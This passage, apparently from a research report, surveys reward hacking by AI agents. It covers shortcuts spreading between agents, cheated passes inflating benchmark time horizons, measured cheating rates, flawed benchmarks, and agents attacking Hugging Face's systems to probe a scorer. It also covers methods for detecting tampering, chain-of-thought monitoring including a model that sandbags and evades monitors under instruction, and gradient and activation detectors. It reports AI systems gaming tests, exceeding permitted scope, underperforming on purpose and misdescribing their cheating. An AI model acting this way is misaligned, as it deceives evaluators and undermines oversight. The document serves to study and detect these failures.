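A proper test would run the same models on possible and impossible versions of the same tasks and count failed attempts to cheat as well as successful ones. ImpossibleBench's cheating rate leaves out failed attempts, so an agent that tries to cheat and fails is counted the same as one that never tries. This may be one reason the measured rate was higher on tasks whose original versions were easier. Ghosh compares possible and impossible versions, but only for a few models from one company.

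### Shortcuts that spread between agents

The agents described so far worked alone, but developers increasingly have several agents share code and plans. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues tested whether one agent's shortcuts can spread to others. They trained small open models with an evaluator that could be fooled, then gave the resulting code to agents without this training. They counted a new program as a hack only if it contained a known shortcut, passed that evaluator and failed a stricter one.

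The shortcuts spread, including to much stronger models. After seeing ten passing programs from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a shortcut in 85% of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. But when GPT-5.5 had failed and received feedback, it then adopted a shortcut in up to about a quarter of cases. Shortcuts also spread through written plans and shared records of past work.

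Hu and colleagues derive a condition for whether a rare shortcut becomes more common as each agent learns from the programs of the one before. Let *k* be the number of example programs an agent sees, θ the probability that it uses the shortcut when exactly one of them contains it, and *u* the probability that it succeeds when none do. The share of hacks among passing programs grows if

R = *k*θ / *u*

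is greater than 1, and shrinks if R is less than 1. With five examples and θ = 0.1, R is 0.63 if the agent solves 80% of tasks honestly, so the shortcut dies out. If the agent solves only 30%, R is 1.67 and the shortcut spreads. On easier tasks, plenty of honest programs pass the evaluator and dilute the hacks. The formula assumes that the agent picks its examples at random and never invents the shortcut itself.

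These experiments show that hacking can spread, but not how often it does in practice. Hu and colleagues deliberately produced the first hacking agents by training them on documents about the test environment and then on the weak evaluator. Agents that had gone through only one of those steps passed on almost none of the hacking.

Every agent submitted fewer hacks when it had to check whether its own code really solved the task, though most still submitted some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed its tests.

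## Benchmark scores that stop measuring capability

An agent that passes a project's tests without doing the task misleads the project's developers. A false pass in a benchmark can mislead many more people, because companies and governments use benchmark scores to compare models and judge how dangerous they are. One of the best-known scores is METR's *time horizon*, which is the length of the software tasks that an agent completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take humans.

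### From task results to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. To estimate how long each task takes a person, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. (For times of 2 and 8 hours, this is 4 hours.) An agent then attempts the same task several times, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a failure.

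The method assumes that an agent's chance of passing falls smoothly as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

Here *t* is the human time for the task, while *h* and β describe the agent. Logistic regression finds the values of *h* and β that make the agent's passes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the agent's chance of passing falls as tasks get longer. With *h* = 4 hours and β = 1, the predicted pass rate is 80% for one-hour tasks, 50% for four-hour tasks and 20% for 16-hour tasks.

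METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always passed around a third of tasks of about that length, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every four-hour task. It also doesn't mean that the agent can work for four hours.

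The evidence is thinnest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. When METR (2026) announced its current suite of 228 tasks, 31 of them took people 8 hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of those, and the rest were estimates. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time.

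The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and allowed for a curved relationship between the two. They found that difficulty for AI systems hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

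### How three tasks can triple the horizon

Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks once each, and reviewers find that it cheated on three of the longest.

| Human time | Honest passes | Cheated passes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The evaluators can count the three cheated passes as failures, drop them from the data, or count them as successes. Fitting the formula to each version gives these results.

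| Cheated passes count as | 16-hour tasks passed | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 2 of 10 | 4.6 hours | 57 minutes |
| Missing data | 2 of 7 | 5.8 hours | 56 minutes |
| Successes | 5 of 10 | 12.7 hours | 55 minutes |

Counting the cheated passes on three of the 40 tasks as successes nearly triples the 50% horizon. The extra passes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length, and the test has no tasks over 16 hours that could lower the estimate. If one of the five failures had also been a cheated pass, counting all four as successes would put the horizon at about 25 hours, longer than any task in the test.

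The 80% horizon falls slightly as the agent gets credit for more passes, because the flatter curve also predicts more failures on short tasks. METR found a similar effect in real data. When it changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better.

Genuine results on a few tasks can change the estimate almost as much. METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes using only its private tasks. A few public machine-learning tasks, on which the model did unusually well, accounted for nearly all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

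### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. METR defines cheating as improving performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

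| Cheated attempts count as | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve, so they account for which tasks happened to be in the suite, but not for the choice between the three rules or any cheats reviewers may have missed.

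METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities because the result depends too heavily on how METR detects and scores cheating. Dropping the cheated attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and METR already considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite. The 11.3-hour figure is below that limit, but it depends on the same disputed attempts. METR adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, as the results from ImpossibleBench also suggest.

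METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published evaluation. METR says that OpenAI was checking for confidential information and that the review didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

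### What a cheated attempt reveals

When an agent passes a task by exploiting a loophole, the pass doesn't show whether it could have done the task without one. Each scoring rule makes a different assumption about this.

Counting cheats as successes is the hardest rule to defend, because it assumes that the agent could have done every one of those tasks honestly. Like the refund agent that copied $31.20, an agent that reads the expected answer in a hidden file hasn't shown that it can work the answer out. Finding the file may take skill, but it's a different skill from the one the task tests.

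Counting cheated tasks as failures assumes that the agent couldn't have done any of them without cheating. This makes sense for measuring how often the agent does the work as instructed, because a user who receives a cheated result hasn't got what they asked for. When the score is used to measure capability, any error this assumption causes is an underestimate, provided reviewers catch every cheat. Underestimating is reasonable for a company deciding whether to buy the agent, but it is the wrong kind of error for a safety evaluator, because an agent could look less dangerous than it is just because it cheats a lot.

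Dropping the attempts where the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. This is doubtful because agents often cheat when they're stuck. In the Countdown experiments, o4-mini sometimes cheated after failing to find a solution. If that is the usual pattern, the dropped attempts are mostly ones that would otherwise have failed, and the resulting horizon is too high. But some agents may take a shortcut on tasks they could do because it's quicker, and dropping those attempts removes ones that would otherwise have succeeded.

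In the invented example, the horizon would be 4.6 hours if the agent could have done none of the three tasks honestly, 5.9 hours if it could have done one, and 12.7 hours if it could have done all three. Dropping the three tasks gives 5.8 hours, almost the same as if it could have done one. We can't tell from the table which of these figures is right.

Repeated attempts can show whether an agent that cheats on a task can also do it honestly. METR runs each task about six times, so if an agent cheats on three attempts and passes the other three honestly, there is little doubt that it can do the task. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this didn't help on the long tasks where METR had no honest attempts left. The most direct solution is to close the loophole and run the task again. When METR updated its suite, it changed or removed a number of tasks, some because they were easy to reward-hack. Repairing tasks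 takes time, and a capable agent may find another loophole.

### How often agents cheat in evaluations

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, states that agents hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in some of the apparently successful runs on long tasks. METR gives only a minimum for the share of these runs that involved cheating. The companies could withdraw from the assessment without public notice and redact information about themselves, so the findings may not cover everything METR saw.

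The right figure for judging a horizon is the share of apparent successes that involved cheating, which can be far higher than the share of all attempts that did. In the invented table, the agent cheated in 7.5% of its attempts, but in 60% of its apparent successes on 16-hour tasks.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers cybersecurity tests in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The models have permission to hack, but only within a set scope. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside that scope or breaks an explicit rule to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut works. Another language model read the full record of each run and flagged the cheating.

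Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, although nobody had prompted them to. The news site The Decoder gives the rates.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. It found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks that how developers train a model matters a great deal. This agrees with the mixed results on coding tasks.

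When asked, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described those attempts as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, and may have misunderstood the rules. AISI therefore doesn't assume that a model that cheats intends to deceive.

These rates don't mean that AISI's published capability scores are inflated by the same amount, because its staff read the transcripts behind those scores and, to the best of their knowledge, no cheating has got through. That assurance depends on the reviewers noticing every cheat, which AISI expects to become harder as models improve.

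In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported on agents cheating in past evaluations run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which an agent finds information that reveals the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring. Their cheating rates count only attempts that passed because the agent cheated.

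| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Looked up answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code to suit the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed a server without using the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These are also lower bounds, and they are far below AISI's rates. The models were older, and the rates exclude failed attempts, which CAISI found were much more common. On Cybench, whose tasks also involve finding a hidden string, every model tried at least once to guess the string without solving the task. Some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess was correct.

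The averages also hide differences between models. All five cases of disabled checks or test-specific code on SWE-bench Verified came from o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks, so its rate was about 1%. Inflating a score by one percentage point usually matters little, but it matters more when two models are one point apart and only one score is inflated.

Looking up an answer isn't always cheating in ordinary work. A developer might be pleased if an agent found that someone had already fixed the bug. CAISI therefore defines cheating by what the evaluator wanted to measure, rather than by whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. If the evaluator wants to know whether an agent can repair a fault that nobody has repaired before, a pass that depends on a published repair isn't evidence of that ability, even if the agent did nothing wrong.

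### Agents that wanted to understand the scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to get the answers.

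The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. In a shorter account of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks.

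The circumstances make this explanation plausible. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to pass honestly because of mistakes in the benchmark. They could already produce the strings that the benchmark accepted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the strings. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents were trying to satisfy a stricter scorer than the real one.

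Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others about the scorer, so wanting to pass their own tests can't directly explain everything they did.

The finding about motive has several limits. An agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small part of the activity was also missing from their data. OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information, though the investigators say they noted any redactions that mattered to their conclusions. The word "primarily" in their conclusion is also a judgement about which of several reasons mattered most.

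### Tests that reject correct work

A faulty test can make a score too low, just as cheating makes it too high. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs from real software projects, in August 2024, and developers widely used it to compare coding agents. The agent sees the code and a description of the bug, but not the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem.

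They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the solution that the description didn't mention. For example, one project's tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that gave the function any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that nobody had asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

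The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to review problems that its model often failed. The flawed problems it found number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. If agents can't pass any of these honestly and all the other problems are sound, a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The slower progress that OpenAI had noticed may therefore be due more to flaws in the benchmark than to limits in the models.

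Models can exceed that limit if they have inside knowledge, and OpenAI found evidence that they have it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their official solutions from memory.

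This differs from the lookups that CAISI found, because the models had learned the solutions in training and didn't have to do anything improper during the test. It also means that a SWE-bench Verified score can contain errors in both directions, since an agent may fail one problem after repairing the fault correctly and pass another because it remembers what the tests require. Even if the overall score is about right, it would still give a misleading comparison between an agent that has seen the solutions and one that hasn't.

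OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, then audited that too a few months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and has withdrawn its recommendation.

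This audit also looked for tests that were too easy to pass. The engineers identified low test coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An 80.3% score means about 587 passes, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on broken tasks. Tests with low coverage can account for at most about 69 of these. The other 36 or more were on tasks with some other main fault, such as a test that demanded an unstated detail. The model may have guessed the detail from the surrounding code or seen the official solution in training, and the score doesn't show which. OpenAI found that such exposure was rarer for this benchmark but did happen.

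## Detecting a false signal from reasoning and internal states

The checks described so far look at what an agent did, using held-out tests, impossible tests, or judges and classifiers that read the trajectory. Suppose every measurement looks good for a batch of the shop's refunds. The tickets are marked "resolved", the log shows the payments, and the customers have confirmation emails. If some of the refunds are still false, the only evidence left may be in how the agent produced these results. Researchers look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it acts and in its *internal states*, the numbers a neural network calculates between its input and its output.

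### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its central part, a *predictor*, takes the camera's footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the system took them. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system searches for the actions whose predicted video the model rates highest.

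Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge the sequences only by the video. One sequence might stop a thief, and another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, yet both get a good rating. But to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, the predictor must take the tampering into account somewhere in its calculation. Christiano and colleagues mean this when they say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering.

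A natural remedy is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. However, two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's internal states into human terms, and so reports what a person should believe. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions.

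| Case | Is the diamond there? | What people see | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Open theft | No | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| Clumsy tampering | No | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| Undetectable tampering | No | The diamond | No | Yes |

The first three cases can be in the training data, and both reporters get them right. The fourth would distinguish the reporters, but the people who write the answers would get it wrong. Adding it would make the problem worse, because a human simulator would give the same wrong answer and fit the training data better than a direct translator. In CoinRun, the researchers could fix the same kind of ambiguity by moving the coin in a few training levels.

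The argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. Christiano and colleagues look for worst cases and reject any training method for which they can describe a plausible failure. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss a proposed solution that uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for some irrelevant reason, so the reward doesn't guarantee accuracy.

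### Learning from cases that people can check

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into four datasets. In one, the vault is a list in a short Python program. A protector and a robber each take a few actions, and the program then prints three measurements: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether their description includes the word "Diamond". All three can indicate a diamond when there is none, for example if the robber leaves a rock as hard as a diamond and other code fakes the other two measurements.

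The experiment had the following steps.

1. Roger and colleagues generated 5,000 *trusted* programs from 29 simple kinds of action, chosen so that positive measurements always meant that the diamond was there.
2. They generated 20,000 *untrusted* programs that could also use 76 harder kinds of action. In 40% of these, all the measurements were positive and the diamond was there (a *real positive*). In 10%, all the measurements were positive but the diamond was gone (a *fake positive*).
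3. They trained a language model to predict the measurements from the program's text.
4. They turned this model into a detector without telling it which untrusted positives were fake.
5. They measured the detector's AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones.

For the shop, the trusted set would be refunds someone had checked against the bank's records, and the untrusted set would be all the other refunds.

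The simplest detector learns from only the trusted examples and may generalise correctly to the rest. Most of the others use a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a network's internal states. One probe looks for evidence of tampering by learning to recognise untrusted examples whose measurements disagree. These often come from failed tampering, and successful tampering may look similar inside the network. The dirtiness probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted ones, since fake positives may look less like the trusted examples than real positives do. A third technique removes the direction in the internal states that encodes "all measurements are positive", then trains a probe on the trusted examples using what is left. The last technique, exclusion fine-tuning, omits some untrusted examples when training the model to predict whether all the measurements are positive, so that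 this prediction depends less on signs of tampering.

| Dataset | Example of a fake positive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is gone but all three measurements are right | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | A fictional AI fools an auditor about its profits | Three probing techniques beat the baselines but were far from perfect |
| Edited texts | A text has the expected features for a different reason | The evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
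| Programs | A faulty function passes all its tests | No technique clearly beat the baselines |

The paper's results section says that none of the best techniques came close to a probe trained on the true answers on the diamond dataset, but its summary says that four did. The models had only 350 million to 7 billion parameters, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

One result supports Christiano and colleagues' concern. On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples, which were the easy cases, scored well below 0.5 on the hard ones. This means that they tended to rate fake positives above real ones.

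The evidence-of-tampering probe also depends on tampering sometimes failing, so it has fewer examples to learn from when the agent is more skilled. If an agent tampers with three sensors and has an independent 80% chance of fooling each one, it fools all three 51% of the time and only one or two of them 48% of the time. The probe then gets almost one inconsistent example for every complete deception. If the agent's chance of fooling each sensor is 99%, the probe gets only about 3 inconsistent examples for every 100 complete deceptions.

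Roger and colleagues wrote the fake positives themselves, and no agent was trying to evade the detectors. If a detector's score became part of the reward, training would favour both honest outcomes and any tampering that the detector missed.

### Looking for unusual processing

Some later work uses *mechanistic anomaly detection*, which treats a response as suspicious if the model's internal states differ from those on trusted examples. This requires no examples of tampering. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned only from easy questions with names from the first group. The test used hard questions and names that the detectors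 had not seen.

The best type of detector had an average AUROC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but only 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, even though it could also use unlabelled test examples. On Llama, every non-arithmetic task averaged below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Different detectors also tended to do badly on the same tasks, so combining them might not help much. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with only one name for each behaviour, which suggests the detectors had partly learned to recognise a name instead of faulty reasoning.

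On Mistral, the detector did nearly as well (0.926) on questions where the rule of thumb happened to give the right answer. A detector like this might therefore catch the refund agent that copied $31.20 from the answer file, even though the refund was correct.

This approach requires trusted examples but no labelled failures. It assumes that false successes involve unusual processing and that honest ones do not. The assumption fails when an agent correctly handles its first refund in a foreign currency, because its processing will look unusual then too. Using the score as a reward would encourage the agent to keep its processing close to the trusted examples, which would discourage new honest methods as well as new ways to cheat.

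*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far a response can be attributed to trusted data, rather than analysing internal states. It tests the method on *backdoors*, hidden triggers that researchers train into a model, because there is no reliable source of models that reason deceptively on their own. A method that detects backdoors may not detect shortcuts that a model learns in ordinary training.

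### Reading the written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second language model can read it and judge whether the first is exploiting a loophole. This requires no labelled examples, and a person can check the judgment by reading the same text. Such a monitor could have caught the Countdown model, which wrote that its search had failed and then rewrote the test.

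The method assumes that the text contains the considerations that led to the answer, but it doesn't always. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a maths problem contains its own answer, 6, as a disguised hint. The model answered 5 without the hint, but with it wrote a plausible derivation of 6 that never mentioned the hint.

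OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

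These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what Astra can do under instruction, not how often it hides something in ordinary use. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in seemingly unrelated text. But if a monitor finds fewer incriminating statements, the model may be misbehaving less or writing less about its misbehaviour, and developers can't tell which from the monitor alone. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing models that go beyond the chain of thought.

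Using the monitor's verdict as a reward would make false signals harder to detect. A policy can avoid a penalty for incriminating reasoning by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Both options earn the same reward if the shortcut still passes the test, and leaving out a sentence may be much easier than solving the task. Developers would then see fewer warnings even if the policy cheated just as often.

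### Gradient fingerprints

Wang and colleagues propose a method that uses the *gradient*, the direction in which training would change the model's parameters to make a particular response more likely. They hypothesize that exploiting a loophole and solving a problem involve different calculations and therefore produce different gradients. The method doesn't depend on the model disclosing the exploit in its reasoning.

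1. They give the model a prompt and its own response, and calculate the gradient without changing the model. To save time, they use only the five layers that transform the internal states most, and a small set of extra parameters added to those layers.
2. They compress the result to 1,024 numbers and scale it to a length of 1. This is the fingerprint.
3. A clustering program sorts the fingerprints into two groups, each with a centre.
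4. An expert reads the 16 responses nearest each centre and decides which group is hacking. In the experiments, GPT-5.3 took the expert's place.
5. Each response gets a score between 0 and 1 based on its squared distances *h* from the hacking centre and *o* from the ordinary one:

score = e^(−*h*) / (e^(−*h*) + e^(−*o*))

With *h* = 0.3 and *o* = 0.5, for example, the score is 0.55, which leans slightly towards hacking.

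To find out which responses were hacks, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct hint with a wrong one. If the model's answer then became wrong, it had depended on the hint. They also tested multiple-choice logic questions, where a model can guess the right option after faulty reasoning, so they used GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning was sound.

They compared the fingerprints with two other methods. The first uses a language model to read the chain of thought, a design taken from a 2025 OpenAI study. The second, TRACE, cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer immediately. If the answer is already right, the model probably didn't need the rest of the reasoning. The table shows F1 scores.

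| Task | Gradient fingerprint | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Programming | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Maths, early in training | 67–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The text monitors were older Qwen2.5 models with 32 or 72 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a better text monitor is possible. A stronger model might still perform poorly. On the programming task, GPT-5.3 judged 94% to 100% of the sampled responses in the ordinary group to be genuine, but only 55% to 59% of that group's responses were genuine according to the hint test. The samples may have been better than the rest of the group, because they were nearest its centre. Genuine responses were much rarer in the other group, at about 9%.

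The clustering step relies on hacking being the main difference among the responses and on both groups being reasonably large. On the maths task, the F1 score fell from 67% to 16% once more than 90% of the responses were hacks, because the clustering program tends to form groups of similar size. Wang and colleagues argue that early detection matters more, since developers can still intervene at that stage. But developers can't tell whether the detector has stopped working unless they know how much hacking there is.

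Wang and colleagues used the fingerprints to filter training examples, but didn't use them as a reward. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new responses with correct answers, removed the suspicious ones, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. The table gives the share of problems each model solved without relying on the hint.

| Training | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
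| No loophole in the training data | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Loophole, no intervention | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| Stopped early | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| Then fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| Then fine-tuned on responses chosen by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Then fine-tuned on responses chosen by fingerprint | 37.1% | 23.3% |

The filter helped, but about 12% of the maths responses it kept still failed the hint test. In some of the Countdown models, a much smaller share of hacks in the fine-tuning examples was enough to make hacking common after further reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned on the filtered responses might therefore start hacking again if training continued with the loophole still open.

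Using a fingerprint as a reward would also be slow, since Wang and colleagues report an average runtime of 2.8 minutes per response. Training would change the parameters that determine the fingerprint, so someone would have to keep relabeling the groups. It would also favor hacks whose gradients resemble those of honest work, though nobody has tested how easily training could produce them.

### Learning from labelled shortcuts

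A detector can be faster and more accurate if it learns from labelled examples. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trained one on the internal states of two versions of a model, one fine-tuned entirely on reward hacking and the other on ordinary data. It then tested the detector on versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. This method makes responses easy to label, but the labels only show which model wrote a response, not whether the response was a hack.

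Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled 173,561 individual attempts in *HACKTRACE*. An agent built on Qwen3-8B worked on programming problems for up to three turns and could sometimes edit the tests. GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts, looking for altered tests, stored answers and similar shortcuts in the final files, and a fixed rule labelled the rest as honest. The paper's detector scores every *token* (a word or part of a word) in the agent's last turn using the internal states at that point, then averages the eight highest scores. This takes about 3 milliseconds because the agent has already calculated those states.

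Jiang and colleagues measured how often each detector ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem.

| What the detector uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal states and features of the final files | 0.997 |
| Internal states after asking the model whether it was truthful | 0.990–0.993 |
| Internal states during the work | 0.987 |
| Features of the final files | 0.985 |
| Qwen3-8B reading the text | 0.785 |

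Detectors using features of the final files did almost as well as those using internal states, so a simple program written to look for these shortcuts could find most of them. This follows from the labels, which Jiang and colleagues took from a judge that saw only the files and test results. The judge would have missed a shortcut that left no trace there. Like the reporter in the vault, a detector trained on these labels learns to predict what the judge would conclude, which may differ from what happened. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about well-hidden shortcuts.

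The agent also had little reason to hide anything. Its instructions were to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and they explicitly allowed stored answers when it couldn't edit the tests. Without that permission, it used shortcuts only about 1% of the time. The combined detector finds 99% of shortcuts when set to flag 1% of honest attempts. If it did equally well on 10,000 attempts, 1% of which contained a shortcut, it would flag 99 shortcuts and 99 honest attempts, so half of its alarms would be false.

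The choice of label matters even for obvious shortcuts. A detector trained to flag only shortcuts that fooled the tests often ranked attempted shortcuts below honest work, with an AUROC as low as 0.133 when the agent could edit the tests. This happened because most such attempts failed, and the training data labelled them harmless.

### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Jiang and colleagues also tested what happens when training penalises whatever the detector flags. The agent's reward was

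R − λψ

where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is the detector's score from 0 to 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If the detector is certain, a successful shortcut earns 1 − λ, while an honest failure that raises no suspicion earns 0.

| λ | Reward for a detected shortcut | Cheating among passing solutions | Honest passes among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
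| 0.5 | 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 10 | −9 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

At λ = 0.5, the agent still did better by cheating and getting caught than by failing honestly, so the penalty had little effect. The strong penalty almost eliminated the cheating that the judge could recognise and more than tripled the honest passes. Across the settings with strong penalties, however, only 16% to 17% of all attempts were both honest and correct on the hidden tests. Many of the honest programs were still wrong, because a penalty for cheating doesn't prevent ordinary bugs.

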